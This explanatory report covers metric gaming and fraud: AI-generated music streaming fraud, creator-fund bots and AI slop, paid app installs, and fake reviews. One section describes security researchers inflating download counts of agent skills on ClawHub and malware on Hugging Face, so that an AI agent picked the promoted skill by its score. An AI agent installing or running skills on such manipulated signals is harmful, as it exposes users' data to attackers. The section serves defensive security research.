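- **More than $10 million** is the amount that prosecutors alleged in the 2024 indictment.
- **$12 million** comes from an email of February 2024, in which Smith boasted that his existing music had generated over 4 billion streams and that much in royalties since 2019.
- **$8.09 million** is the amount that Smith must forfeit. He agreed in his plea to give up more than $8 million.

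The forfeiture is the most reliable figure for what Smith took because it is the only one backed by a court order. He may have exaggerated in the email, but its two numbers are plausible together. They imply an average royalty of 0.3 cents per stream, somewhat less than the half cent he had assumed in 2017.

### What the "super intelligence" was

The Justice Department's announcement of the sentence describes the case as "Super Intelligence-Assisted" fraud. Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far surpasses people at almost everything, but Smith only had a music generator from 2018, later versions of it, and scripts that played the songs automatically. The company's chief executive told him in August 2020 that the songs were now 10 to 20 times better and that the software could also generate vocals, which suggests that the earlier songs were instrumental. Smith planned the scheme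 himself and paid people to type in the account details. The generator had no part in running it.

The 2024 indictment and Jay Clayton, who was US Attorney when Smith pleaded guilty, both referred to "artificial intelligence". In the October 2026 statement, Clayton's successor, Jamie McDonald, used a new term, "super intelligence". The fraud needed only a cheap supply of songs that could pass as music, but that term makes it sound as though it needed a very advanced system.

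### The Danish case

A Danish court had convicted a man of a similar fraud six months before Smith's arrest. He worked in music distribution and ran his scheme from 2013 to 2019, according to the trade publication CMU (2025). To get enough songs, he changed the tempo and length of existing ones and published them under his own name, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI hits a sour note in US streaming fraud lawsuit* (2024). He became Denmark's 46th highest-earning composer. He was also convicted of copyright infringement over 37 songs, a risk that Smith largely avoided by using machine-made songs.

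The Danish man ran his bots much less carefully than Smith did. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud leads to prison sentence for Danish man*, he had uploaded 689 tracks, and prosecutors told the court that 244 of them received 5.5 million plays in one week. That is about 22,500 plays per track, compared with 463 a week for Smith's bots with a catalogue of 10,000. Just 20 accounts produced most of the plays. Even if "most" means barely half, each account averaged about 137,500 plays that week, or one every 4.4 seconds. At 30 seconds per stream, an account playing one track at a time can log only 20,160 streams in a week, so either the accounts played many tracks at once or many plays were too short to earn anything under a rule like Spotify's.

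*Dane Sentenced to 1,5 years in prison in Historic Streaming Fraud Case* (2024), a statement from RettighedsAlliancen, the Danish rights group that brought the case, reports an original sentence of 18 months, three of them unconditional. On appeal, the Western High Court raised the term to two years. It also confiscated 3.5 million kroner (about $480,000) and fined the man's company 300,000 kroner, according to Dansk Artist Forbund's *Increased penalties for streaming fraud*. The Danish term was longer than Smith's for about a seventeenth of the money, but it also covered the copyright offences. Rightsholders received no compensation, and their representatives told CMU they feared restitution was not possible in practice.

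## Creator funds: bot audiences and mass-produced content

Creator funds are programs through which platforms pay people who post videos, pictures or games according to the attention their work gets, similar to the way streaming services pay by the play. Some operators have sent bots to their own work, much as Michael Smith did. Others have attracted real people with cheap, machine-made material, and it is less clear whether they are gaming the funds.

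### How the funds pay

The online game Fortnite has a fund that closely resembles Spotify's. Players can build game worlds, called islands, for others to visit. The game's developer, Epic Games, puts 40% of the net revenue from its item shop and most other purchases into a monthly pool, which it divides among the islands. An island's share grows with its playtime, the visitors who return on later days, the time played within a week of a purchase, and the new or lapsed players it brings in.

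YouTube pays creators a share of its advertising and subscription revenue. It sets aside 30% of the net revenue from Premium, its main subscription, and allocates this money by members' watch time and views. Creators receive 55% of the amount allocated to long videos and 45% of the amount allocated to Shorts, the site's short vertical videos. If members watched only long videos, creators would get $16.50 of every $100 in net Premium revenue.

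Facebook and TikTok pay for "qualified" views, a filtered count that is smaller than the public one. *TikTok's Creator Rewards Program* (Make Influence, 2026) lists four factors in TikTok's rate: originality, play duration, search value and audience engagement. *How Much Does TikTok Pay Per View in 2026?* (Armstrong, 2026) gives an unofficial estimate of $0.40 to $1.00 per thousand qualified views. Armstrong adds that a video with a million public views may have only half a million qualified ones, so it would earn $200 to $500.

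Most funds also require a minimum audience. The TikTok figures below come from Social Media Today, and the X (formerly Twitter) figures come from The Next Web's *X shuts down revenue sharing on September 7*.

| Program | Main requirements to join | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube Partner Program | 1,000 subscribers, plus 4,000 watch hours in 12 months or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days | Advertising and subscribers' viewing |
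| Facebook Content Monetization | An invitation | Qualified views |
| TikTok Creator Rewards | 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in 30 days | Qualified views of original videos over a minute long |
| X Original Content Rewards | A paid subscription, 500 verified followers and 500,000 home-timeline views in 90 days | Verified users' views of original posts |
| Fortnite engagement payouts | Age 18 or over and a purchase in the past year | Playtime, return visits and new players |

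YouTube uses software and human reviewers to check each channel that reaches the minimum before admitting it, typically within about a month. X also reviews applications, according to Okaz (2026), and pays every two weeks once a creator has earned at least $30.

YouTube has paid creators, artists and media companies more than $100 billion in four years, and its program has over 3 million members. Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026) reports that Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, 35% more than the year before. About 60% of that went to short videos and the rest to Stories, photos and text posts. Fortnite's creators had received over $1 billion by June 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Epic Games has paid out $1 billion to creators* (2026), although some of that came from selling items on their islands.

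### The Fortnite bot case

On October 7, 2025, Epic sued Idris Nahdi and Ayob Nasser, of Dearborn, Michigan, in federal court. Bloomberg Law's *Fortnite Maker Files Fraud, Copyright Suit Over Bot Manipulation* (2025) reports contract and copyright claims against both men and a fraud claim against Nahdi. There are no public reports of a ruling or settlement since then, so the account below is Epic's allegation.

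According to Aftermath's *Epic Games Suing Two Fortnite Island Makers Over Inflated ‘Bot’ Engagement*, the complaint alleges that the pair created more than 20,000 bot accounts between December 2024 and February 2025. They allegedly ran the bots through a cloud gaming service, which lets people play on a remote computer, and programmed them to visit only the pair's own islands. ClickOnDetroit's *Michigan men accused of using bots on Fortnite to steal thousands* (2025) attributes 10,000 accounts to Nahdi and about 5,000 to Nasser, which adds up to only about 15,000.

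Epic found that 80% to 99% of the engagement on nine of the pair's ten islands was artificial. PC Gamer's *Epic sues Fortnite botters who filled their own maps with clankers* gives the lower figure as 88%. An island with 80% artificial engagement has five times the activity its real players produce, and one with 99% has a hundred times. If the formula paid in proportion to activity, the bots would have multiplied the islands' income by the same factors.

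According to the complaint, the defendants used several islands and developer accounts to disguise the scheme "by spreading the fake engagement". Smith did the same with songs, but he had hundreds of thousands. Twenty thousand accounts spread over ten islands is still 2,000 per island. An island takes more work to build than a generated song, which may be why there were so few. The accounts' narrow habits would also have undone much of the disguise, because anyone who traced one island's visitors would have found them on the others too.

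Epic paid the men for December 2024, then investigated and withheld the part of their January and February payments that it attributed to bots. The bot activity dropped after the payments stopped. Epic infers from this that the defendants knew it had detected them. The drop also suggests that the visits were meant to earn money, since ordinary players would have no reason to leave an island because Epic had stopped paying its owner. Epic's current rules delay each payment until 30 days after the end of the month, which leaves some time for checks.

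The complaint gives no exact sum, only "tens of thousands of dollars", as videogamelaw points out. If the total was $50,000, the 20,000 accounts earned an average of $2.50 each, whereas Smith expected about $95 a month from each of his. Such a scheme is profitable only if accounts are nearly free, and Fortnite is free to play. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developers Will Soon Be Able to Sell In-Game Items* (2025) announced that the formula would count only players who had made purchases, so each bot would now need to buy something first.

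Epic argues that the money would otherwise have gone to other developers, as it would in any pro rata pool. The company has banned the two men and removed their islands, and it is seeking damages and a permanent court order. Its copyright claim rests on the game's license, which ends automatically when a player breaks the terms. On this theory, the men infringed Epic's copyright each time they used Fortnite after breaking them.

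### Page counts at Kindle Unlimited

Amazon had trouble with a similar pool a decade earlier. Kindle Unlimited, the e-book subscription it launched in 2014, pays self-published authors from a monthly fund. At first, an author earned a fixed share each time a borrower got past the first 10% of a book. This favored very short books, because a borrower could pass that point within a page or two. In July 2015, Amazon switched to paying for each page read, which made long books more profitable.

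Publishers could inflate the page count because Amazon's system often inferred how much someone had read from the furthest point they reached. Some put a link at the front of a very long book, perhaps promising a bonus, that took readers straight to the back. One tap could register thousands of pages. At roughly half a cent per page, a 3,000-page book earned about $15, more than the $10 a subscriber in the United States paid for the month.

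To reach such lengths, publishers padded their books with old novels or machine-translated text, a practice known as book stuffing. Other operators hired click farms to page through their titles. Amazon eventually capped the pages it would pay for in a single book. The link trick does not fit neatly into either kind of capture, because it credited real customers with pages they had not read. Stuffing is a closer precedent for today's AI-made videos, since the publisher added cheap material to suit the formula and hoped that real customers would get through it.

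### Real viewers, cheap videos

Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025, is the best-known attempt to measure machine-made video on YouTube. Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, defines "AI slop" as careless, low-quality content that people generate automatically to collect views and subscriptions or to sway opinion. It defines "brainrot" as compulsive, nonsensical video, often but not always made with AI.

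In the first of the study's two parts, researchers manually identified channels that published AI slop among the top 100 trending channels in every country. They took each slop channel's views, subscribers and estimated income from Social Blade, a statistics site. According to Daily Dot, they found 278 slop channels among 15,000, with a combined 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and an estimated $117 million in yearly revenue.

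In the second part, Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts that appeared. The first 16 included no AI-made videos or brainrot. Of all 500, 104 (21%) were AI-generated and 165 (33%) were brainrot. The two groups can overlap, so the percentages can't be added.

Kapwing's 21% figure is good evidence that a new user can quickly encounter a lot of AI video, but it is a poor estimate of how much the average user sees. The 500 videos came from one account's feed, where each video depends on what the viewer has done and on the videos before it. An account in another country, or one that skipped faster, could have seen a very different mix. The margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 3.6 percentage points, therefore does not apply. The figure also counts every AI-generated video, including any that a careful artist might have made.

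The income figures are even less reliable. Social Blade does not see what YouTube pays, so it multiplies views by an assumed rate, and Kapwing used the midpoint of the resulting range. The top channel in Kapwing's data, Bandar Apna Dost from India, had 2.07 billion views and an estimated income of $4.25 million a year, or about $2 per thousand views. Creators usually report earning cents per thousand Shorts views. If most of these channels' views came from Shorts, the estimates could be ten or more times too high. Some channels may not be in the payment program, and Kapwing did not check how many views came from bots.

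Even if the $117 million figure is accurate, it is less than 0.5% of the roughly $25 billion YouTube has been paying out each year. The 278 channels are about 1.9% of those surveyed. By either measure, AI slop was a small part of YouTube as a whole in late 2025, though the study missed any channel too small to trend. The share was much higher in some countries. Kapwing counted 20 slop channels in Pakistan's top 100, and South Korea's 11 had 8.45 billion views in total.

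### How operators find what pays

Cheap production lets an operator learn by trial and error. Suppose a fund pays 40 cents per thousand views and each video costs $1 to make. A video needs 2,500 views to break even. If an operator posts 200 videos, and 199 get 500 views each while one gets 2 million, the batch costs $200 and earns about $840. The operator also knows which idea to copy, so the next batch should do better.

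The most successful channels look like the product of this kind of search. Bandar Apna Dost has more than 500 videos, mainly of a realistic monkey in human situations, and Kapwing noticed that many were variations on identical set-ups. South Korea's Three Minutes Wisdom, which typically shows cute pets defeating wild animals, reached 2.02 billion views with 140 videos, an average of over 14 million each. Smith had to keep every song in his catalogue obscure, but operators with real audiences gain from a hit, so they may need large numbers of videos only until they find a theme that works.

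The journalist Max Read found that most producers live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya, Brazil and Vietnam, where YouTube can pay more than the median wage, according to The Decoder's summary of his comments to the Guardian. At 40 cents per thousand views, 750,000 views bring in $300, which would be a poor month's income in New York but a useful one in many other places.

Facebook also pays for still images, which can be cheaper to make than video. In 2024, the news site 404 Media reported that Facebook's bonus program was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI-made pictures. These people learned what to make from YouTube tutorials and guides sold on Telegram, so newcomers could start with subjects that had already worked for others. Fortune (2025) reports that Facebook has since been merging the program into Content Monetization, which still covers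 photos.

Operators can get cheap material without AI by copying other people's clips, which costs even less than generating new ones. The Desk (2026) reports that X canceled its revenue-sharing agreements with some accounts that only reposted pictures and videos from elsewhere online.

### Whether real views can be wrong

If millions of people watch a video of a monkey, the metric may not have failed. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, has argued that the proportion of AI in a video does not make it better or worse. People have always enjoyed entertainment that critics considered worthless, and "slop" is partly a judgment of taste. On this view, the operators discovered what an audience wanted, and they deserved the fund's rewards. The channels' 221 million subscriptions offer some support for this view, because subscribing is more deliberate than letting a video play.

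A view records only that somebody looked. A feed can start the next video before the viewer has chosen it, and a person may keep watching just to work out whether an animal is real. Kapwing describes brainrot as "moreish by design", meaning that it leaves people wanting more whether or not they are glad they watched. Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein, who studied more than a hundred Facebook pages that posted AI-made images, also found in 2024 that many commenters did not seem to realize the pictures were synthetic. Someone who congratulates the craftsman in such a picture on his carving is engaged, but wrongly believes that the man and his work exist.

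Part of this dispute is about what views are supposed to measure. A viewer may enjoy a stolen clip as much as the original, so X's view counts could have tracked enjoyment well. But The Desk reports that X's former product head, Nikita Bier, wanted the program to reward people who shared original material, and a view count doesn't show who made a clip. Advertisers want sales, which views can also measure poorly even when they track enjoyment well.

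If a platform wants viewers to enjoy its videos, it could ask a random sample of them whether a video was worth their time. It would need to compare AI-made videos with others that have similar watch times, since otherwise the results would mostly show that people prefer videos they finish. Surveys can also be biased, because respondents may be embarrassed to admit they liked some videos, such as one of a talking monkey.

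Retention data avoid that problem but cannot easily distinguish enjoyment from habit. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in *Digital Addiction* (2022) that self-control problems accounted for 31% of social media use among the Americans they studied. If that is roughly right, people would prefer to cut down on much of their watching, and a high completion rate, or even a daily return visit, is weak evidence that a video was valuable.

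A more convincing test would be an experiment in which a platform hid mass-produced videos from a random half of its users for several months, then compared how satisfied the two groups were and how many people had left. If users who couldn't see the videos were less satisfied or more likely to leave, the videos were probably meeting a real demand. If they watched a little less but were happier, view counts had overstated the videos' value. A narrower test would be to label machine-made pictures. If a picture lost most of its appeal once people knew a machine had made it, some of its popularity had come from people mistakenly believing that a person made it.

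Advertisers' behavior is useful evidence about sales, particularly if they compare purchases by people who did and did not see an ad beside this material. Their general reluctance to appear next to it is weaker evidence, since a brand may avoid videos that viewers love. Kapwing's figures measure only how much people watched and what that might have earned, so they cannot settle the question for viewers or advertisers. The case for calling the practice gaming is strongest for copied clips and deceptive pictures, and weakest for channels whose viewers know what they are getting and return for it.

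## App-store charts and download counts

A developer can profit from buying installs that are worthless in themselves, because they can raise the app's rank and bring in customers who may see ads or buy things in the app. App stores don't pay developers per install, unlike creator funds, which pay per view.

### What moves an app up

App stores rank apps in search results and in top charts, such as the most popular free games, but keep their exact formulas secret. *FairPlay* (2017), a study of fraud on Google's Android store, Google Play, says that reviews, ratings and install counts are known to be fundamental to search rank. *RacketStore* (Hernandez, Recabarren and colleagues, 2021) lists the same three among the strongest factors and adds that developers need a top-five place in keyword searches to make money in a crowded market.

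*Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store* (Farooqi, Feal and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google's top charts also count engagement, such as how long people use an app. The evidence that the charts count retention (whether people keep the app) is less direct. Some promoters sell "retention installs", in which workers leave an app on their phones for a long time, so their customers presumably think retention helps.

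A burst of bought installs pays for itself if the resulting rank attracts enough real users. Farooqi and colleagues put the cost of an incentivized install, in which the user gets a reward for installing, at about $0.06, compared with $1.22 for an ordinary install through advertising. At those prices, 10,000 incentivized installs cost $600, the same as 492 ordinary ones. The burst is the better deal if it brings in at least 492 extra real users, or about one for every 20 installs bought.

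The real threshold is higher because the six cents covers only the user's payment, and the developer also has to pay the companies in between. If their cut doubled the price, the burst would need to attract one person for every ten installs. The installs also have to come close together, because charts favor recent volume.

### The 2020 study of paid installs

In the market that Farooqi and colleagues studied, a developer gave an offer to an install platform, which displayed it inside "affiliate" apps that promised easy money. Users got a small payment for completing the offer. Apple banned the practice at the time. Google discouraged it but allowed it as long as nobody used it to manipulate the store's metrics.

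The researchers first bought installs themselves. They published a simple app for recording voice memos and ordered 500 installs from each of three platforms. They received 1,679 in total, and two of the platforms delivered theirs within two hours. The app's public install count rose from zero to more than 1,000, but only seven people pressed the record button the day after installing. A few installs showed signs of automation, including 18 from modified phones on the same Wi-Fi network. Most seemed to come from real people who regularly installed apps for small sums, but these installs were no better evidence of the app's quality than installs by bots would have been.

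To see who else was buying, the researchers wrote software that opened eight affiliate apps, scrolled through the offers and recorded the data behind them. Between March and June 2019, they found 2,126 offers for 922 apps on seven platforms. Of these, 47% required users only to install and open the app and paid $0.06 on average. The rest required more, such as reaching level 10 of a game, and paid $0.52 on average. Offers that required a purchase paid $2.98.

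The researchers then compared the advertised apps with 300 others. They separated platforms that vetted developers from those that let almost anyone start a campaign, sometimes for as little as $20.

| Apps | Public install count rose | Entered a top chart |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison apps | 6 of 300 (2%) | 8 of 261 (3.1%) |
| Advertised on vetted platforms | 61 of 492 (12%) | 24 of 320 (7.5%) |
| Advertised on unvetted platforms | 88 of 538 (16%) | 12 of 484 (2.5%) |

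The chart column leaves out apps that were already in a chart at the start. Apps on unvetted platforms did no better in the charts than the comparison apps, perhaps because most of their offers required no activity and engagement helps an app's chart ranking. Most offers on vetted platforms did require activity. The game World on Fire entered the top-grossing chart a few days after its developer, or someone working for the developer, began paying people to make a purchase in it.

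These results are correlations, as the researchers acknowledged. A developer who pays for installs is probably also advertising in other ways, and either could have helped the app. Install counts are also hard to compare because Google displays them in steps, such as 100 to 500, so a small app needs only a few hundred new users to reach the next step, while an app with a million may need millions. The typical app on an unvetted platform had between 100 and 1,000 installs, and the comparison group included some of the most popular apps in the store, so part of the gap may reflect app size. The best causal evidence comes from the voice-memo app, which had no other source of installs, but it shows only that paying for installs could raise the public count.

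Some developers may not have known what they were buying. The researchers wrote to the developers of 136 popular apps. Three replied, and all were unaware of the offers and believed someone had defrauded them. One had hired several marketing companies to find ordinary users. A marketer who charges $1.22 for an install and supplies a six-cent one can keep most of the difference, so marketers can game the client's own metric too.

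Google rarely reversed the gains. The public download count fell for about 2% of the apps on unvetted platforms and for none of those on vetted platforms.

### Search-rank workers

Other sellers offer reviews along with installs. For *The Art and Craft of Fraudulent App Promotion in Google Play* (2019), Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues interviewed 18 people who did this work, 13 of them in Bangladesh. They also examined 1,164 accounts that another 39 workers said they controlled. The interviewees charged between $0.50 and $6 per review, averaging $2.16.

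Nine of the 18 interviewees used real people who posted from their own accounts, and some of the nine also kept fake accounts. One interviewee described a company of about 150 staff that organized 15,000 such people through chat groups. Another belonged to a team of 13 that controlled 80,000 accounts, or more than 6,000 each. The interviewees used software mainly to maintain accounts rather than to produce the reviews that customers and Google could see. Three used scripts to log in to their accounts and keep them active. Only one offered to post reviews with bots, and the others said they wrote theirs by hand.

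This mixture makes the workers hard to tell from ordinary users. Most interviewees said Google had deleted less than 5% of their reviews, though four put it at 10% to 20%. The interviewees had an interest in sounding effective, but later data also suggest that many such reviews stayed up. Hernandez and colleagues recruited workers and ordinary users to install a monitoring app on 803 devices. The workers' devices held 10,310 Gmail accounts, and Google Play was still showing 217,041 reviews from those accounts.

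About 69% of those devices looked much like an ordinary person's in daily use, but a classifier could still separate workers' devices from the rest with an F1 score of 95% (a measure that penalizes both missed workers and false positives). The two groups differed most in the number of accounts on a device, the number of apps reviewed and the time between installing an app and reviewing it. But about two-thirds of the devices in the study belonged to workers. The share among all Android users is surely much smaller, so the same classifier would flag many more honest people for every worker it caught.

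### AI-written reviews

Language models can now do the writing those workers did by hand. *Generative AI is accelerating the spread of fake reviews and malicious apps* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that DoubleVerify, which sells fraud detection to advertisers, found tens of thousands of AI-generated reviews supporting thousands of malicious apps on Apple's and Google's stores and on connected TVs. Some of the apps installed malware that faked audio playback so their makers could charge advertisers for listeners who didn't exist.

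DoubleVerify identified more than three times as many apps with AI-written reviews in 2024 as in the same period of 2023. Some of that increase could come from better detection, and the company benefits from a growing problem. Some reviews contained giveaways such as "I am a language model", and the researchers found others by looking for phrases repeated across huge numbers of reviews. This method may miss the best fakes, such as varied reviews that a worker produces with a model. An increase is still plausible, since a model can write a review for far less than $2.16.

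### Freecash

Freecash, owned by the Berlin company Almedia, resembles the affiliate apps in the 2020 study but is much larger. Game publishers pay Almedia when a user reaches a certain level or makes a purchase, and Almedia passes part of the money on to the user. Apple removed an earlier version in 2024. In mid-2025, Apple added a rule that explicitly allows this kind of rewarded app, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Almedia then acquired an existing rewards app and rebuilt Freecash.

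In January 2026, ads on TikTok showed a young woman excited about being "hired by TikTok" to watch videos and promised up to $35 an hour. Malwarebytes' *Get paid to scroll TikTok?* (2026) reports that the app instead sent people to mobile games and paid them for completing challenges, sometimes just a cent for a few minutes of daily play. TikTok said the ads broke its rules on financial misrepresentation and removed some of them. Almedia blamed the most misleading ones on affiliates, independent promoters it pays to bring in users, and later said it had expelled one affiliate.

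*The App That Tricked TikTok To The Top of the App Store* (Ariel, 2026) estimates that Freecash's downloads across both stores rose from 876,000 in October 2025 to 5.5 million in January and almost 6 million in February. The app reached number 2 in the US App Store and spent nearly every day from January 8 to the end of February in the top five. Ariel, whose company sells app data, thinks that visibility, word of mouth and the promise of cash kept it growing after the TikTok ads had gone. A self-reinforcing chart would produce this pattern, but advertising could also have kept the app near the top. Almedia's chief executive, Moritz Holländer, put the company's advertising budget at more than $300 million a year.

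Apple removed Freecash from the App Store on April 13, after the news site TechCrunch asked about it. 9to5Mac's *Apple pulls fake Ledger app and Freecash in rough day* includes a statement from Apple that it had also terminated the developer's account, citing rules against misleading business practices and attempts to scam users. Google removed the Android version within days. Almedia denied deceptive marketing and said its apps complied with both stores' policies. Holländer attributed the removals to inaccurate media coverage. Freecash returned to Google Play on May 7 and to the App Store on June 17.

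The misleading ads, the chart position and the removal are well established, and Holländer acknowledged that some affiliates had made exaggerated or misleading claims. There is much less evidence of fake activity. MacRumors' *Apple Removes Freecash App From App Store After Months of Data Harvesting* (2026), which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting, says the app "appears to have used bots and fake ratings". iClarified (2026) suggests that fake reviews may have helped its 4.7-star rating. Neither says how many downloads or ratings were fake, Apple did not mention bots in its stated reasons, and Almedia denied driving artificial traffic. TechCrunch also suspected that Almedia had used another developer's account to get around the 2024 removal, but only the change of account is documented.

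Even if every download came from a real person, the chart was a poor guide to quality, because many people had installed Freecash expecting to be paid for watching TikTok. Filtering out bots would not have removed those downloads.

### Download counts for code and AI models

Programmers also use popularity to choose software. They get much of their code from public registries, and AI models from hubs such as Hugging Face. These sites often display download counts, which can be even easier to fake than app installs. A download may not require an account, and automated systems legitimately fetch the same files repeatedly.

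ClawHub is a marketplace of "skills" for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's computer. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that lets the agent do something new, such as manage a calendar. In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless test skill called "What Would Elon Do" and gave it 4,000 fake downloads, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. The skill reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries installed it before he ended the experiment, according to The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*.

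That March, the security company Silverfort tried the same idea. Its *Hijacking trust* (2026) describes a flaw in ClawHub that let anyone raise a skill's download count without limit. Silverfort added more than 20,000 downloads to its own email and calendar skill, which rose to first place in its category within minutes. Over the next six days, users' agents ran the skill about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. Each time, the skill sent Silverfort the user's name and network domain. A criminal could have taken passwords or files instead. There were probably fewer than 3,900 users, since an agent could run the skill more than once. Silverfort had no identical skill with an honest count, so it is unclear how many of the runs were due to the false downloads. ClawHub fixed the flaw within a day of hearing about it.

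In May, criminals used the same kind of false popularity in a real attack. They copied the description of an OpenAI model called Privacy Filter and uploaded it to Hugging Face with a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), from another security company, HiddenLayer, reports that the copy became the site's top trending item, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the copy, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. Nobody has published a count of the victims, and it can't be worked out from the download total because most of the downloads may be fake.

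Hugging Face removed the copy, but a few hours at the top of the ranking may be enough for an attacker to steal passwords. Michael Smith, by contrast, needed his bots to keep playing songs for years.

### When software reads the ranking

Silverfort also asked its own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the test skill and explained that it had the highest score. This was a single demonstration by a company that sells security products, but ClawHub's public code confirms that the score depends partly on downloads.

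Fake download counts can do more harm when agents choose what to install, partly because agents may all choose the same way. If 1,000 people look for a calendar skill and 30% of them take the top result, a skill that reaches first place through fake downloads gains 300 installs. If 1,000 agents each take the skill with the highest score, it gains all 1,000. These downloads are real, so they add to the skill's lead and make the original fakes harder to notice.

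An agent can also find, install and run a skill without its owner seeing the name. Someone who installs a disappointing game can delete it, but a skill may be able to read email and files as soon as it runs. Snyk's *ToxicSkills*, a scan by another security vendor, confirmed malicious content in 76 of 3,984 skills on ClawHub, or about one in 52. An agent that picked skills at random would usually avoid the malicious ones, but one that relies on download counts will pick whichever skill an attacker has promoted.

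People rarely read code before installing it, but an agent can use a language model to inspect a short skill in seconds. Silverfort has released a plugin that makes OpenClaw do this before each installation. The inspection can miss well-disguised code, but fake downloads don't help a skill pass it.

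## Fake reviews and star ratings

Unlike a download count, an average rating gets harder to move as reviews accumulate. To raise an average of *r* stars from *n* reviews to *s* stars, a seller needs

*k* = *n*(*s* − *r*)/(5 − *s*)

extra five-star reviews. Going from 3.9 to 4.3 stars takes about 0.57 new reviews for every existing one. That is 29 reviews for a product that has 50, but 2,858 for a product that has 5,000. If the site rounds to one decimal place, an average of 4.25 is enough, and the numbers fall to 24 and 2,334. Higher ratings are harder to improve. A product with 50 reviews would need 67 more to go from 4.3 to 4.7.

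Fake reviews can lower a good rating much more easily than they can raise it, because one star is much further from the average than five stars is. Seven one-star reviews would take a rival with 50 reviews from 4.3 stars to 3.9.

The number of reviews also matters, and was the most important factor in a survey of 2,000 Amazon shoppers cited by The Markup (2020). *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) says that both the rating and the review count probably affected a product's position in Amazon's search results. A bought review can therefore persuade shoppers who see the product and also increase how many see it.

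### Who cheated on Yelp

Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, runs a filter that sets suspicious reviews aside. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used the filtered reviews of restaurants, roughly 16% of the total, as a stand-in for fakes. Restaurants were more likely to fake reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which benefit less from Yelp, were less likely to do so. Restaurants facing more competition tended to receive more unfavorable fakes, presumably from rivals.

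We would expect much of this from the arithmetic above, since a fake review helps a restaurant most when it has few real ones. But the filter is an imperfect measure of fraud. If it flags praise for little-known restaurants more readily, it could produce the same pattern even if all restaurants cheated equally. Luca and Zervas therefore also looked at businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting soliciting fake reviews, and these data supported their main results.

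### How Amazon sellers bought reviews

Sherry He and colleagues directly observed Amazon sellers buying fake reviews. The sellers advertised products in private Facebook groups, where members bought an item, gave it five stars and got their money back through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid reviewers a commission, which averaged $6.24. Because the reviewers had bought the items, Amazon labeled their reviews "Verified Purchase". In 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups on a typical day, with an average of 16,000 members each, although many people probably belonged to several.

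Research assistants joined the groups and identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. The median product had been on sale for about five months and had 45 reviews. The average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products. Earlier purchases of fake reviews may have raised some of these ratings, which could explain the apparent conflict with the Yelp finding about weak reputations. Sales of the products had tended to fall in the weeks before the researchers first saw the sellers recruiting.

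The seller's main cost for a fake review was the product itself. In one of the researchers' examples, an item sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. A fake review costs the seller the $15 item plus about $4.37 in sales tax, PayPal fees and Amazon's commission, or $19.37. A genuine sale earns $8, so the seller recovers this cost if the review leads to 2.4 extra sales. If a better-made item at the same price costs $20 to make, each review has to lead to 8.1 extra sales, so fake reviews are more profitable for sellers of cheaply made goods.

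At $19.37 each, the 29 reviews in the first example would cost about $560, and the seller would need 70 extra sales to recover the money. The 2,858 reviews would cost about $55,000 and require about 6,900 extra sales.

### What the bought reviews achieved

After sellers began recruiting paid reviewers, their products' average rating for the week rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Average sales, including purchases by the paid reviewers, rose from around 16 units a week to roughly 20. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results. The boost to ratings faded within two to four weeks, but the better search position lasted longer.

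Many sellers also cut prices and bought advertising when they bought reviews, so the rise in sales doesn't prove that the reviews worked. Better evidence comes from mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products happened to start buying reviews around that time and gained few or none. Their products' sales rank worsened by about 22%, whereas the rank of products whose sellers had bought reviews at other times improved by about 16%.

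The purge coincided with the start of pandemic lockdowns in the United States, which could have affected the 74 products differently from the others. However, He and colleagues adjusted for weekly changes that affected all products. They also repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, and the gap disappeared.

Ratings and sales fell after the buying stopped. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a shorter account of the research by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, reports that the weekly average rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks of the last recruiting post. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when the buying began, more than 20% of new ratings two months after it ended were one-star. The products nevertheless kept most of their improved search position for at least two months.

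Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, and the deletions seemed well targeted. But the median deleted review had been up for 53 days, and the median recruiting campaign lasted only six days. By the time Amazon acted, most sellers had already made the extra sales.

### Whether fake reviews harm shoppers

The rise in one-star reviews suggests that most of the products were poor. Some economists had argued that fake reviews could be harmless, or even useful, if most were bought by sellers of good products trying to get noticed, but real customers would then have kept giving high ratings after the campaign. Some customers may have given one star to correct an inflated average rather than because the product was terrible, but they had still received something worse than the rating led them to expect.

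In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues report an experiment with 10,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants chose among five equally priced products on a site that resembled Amazon. Fake reviews made them more likely to choose a worse product, with an estimated loss of about 12 cents for each dollar spent.

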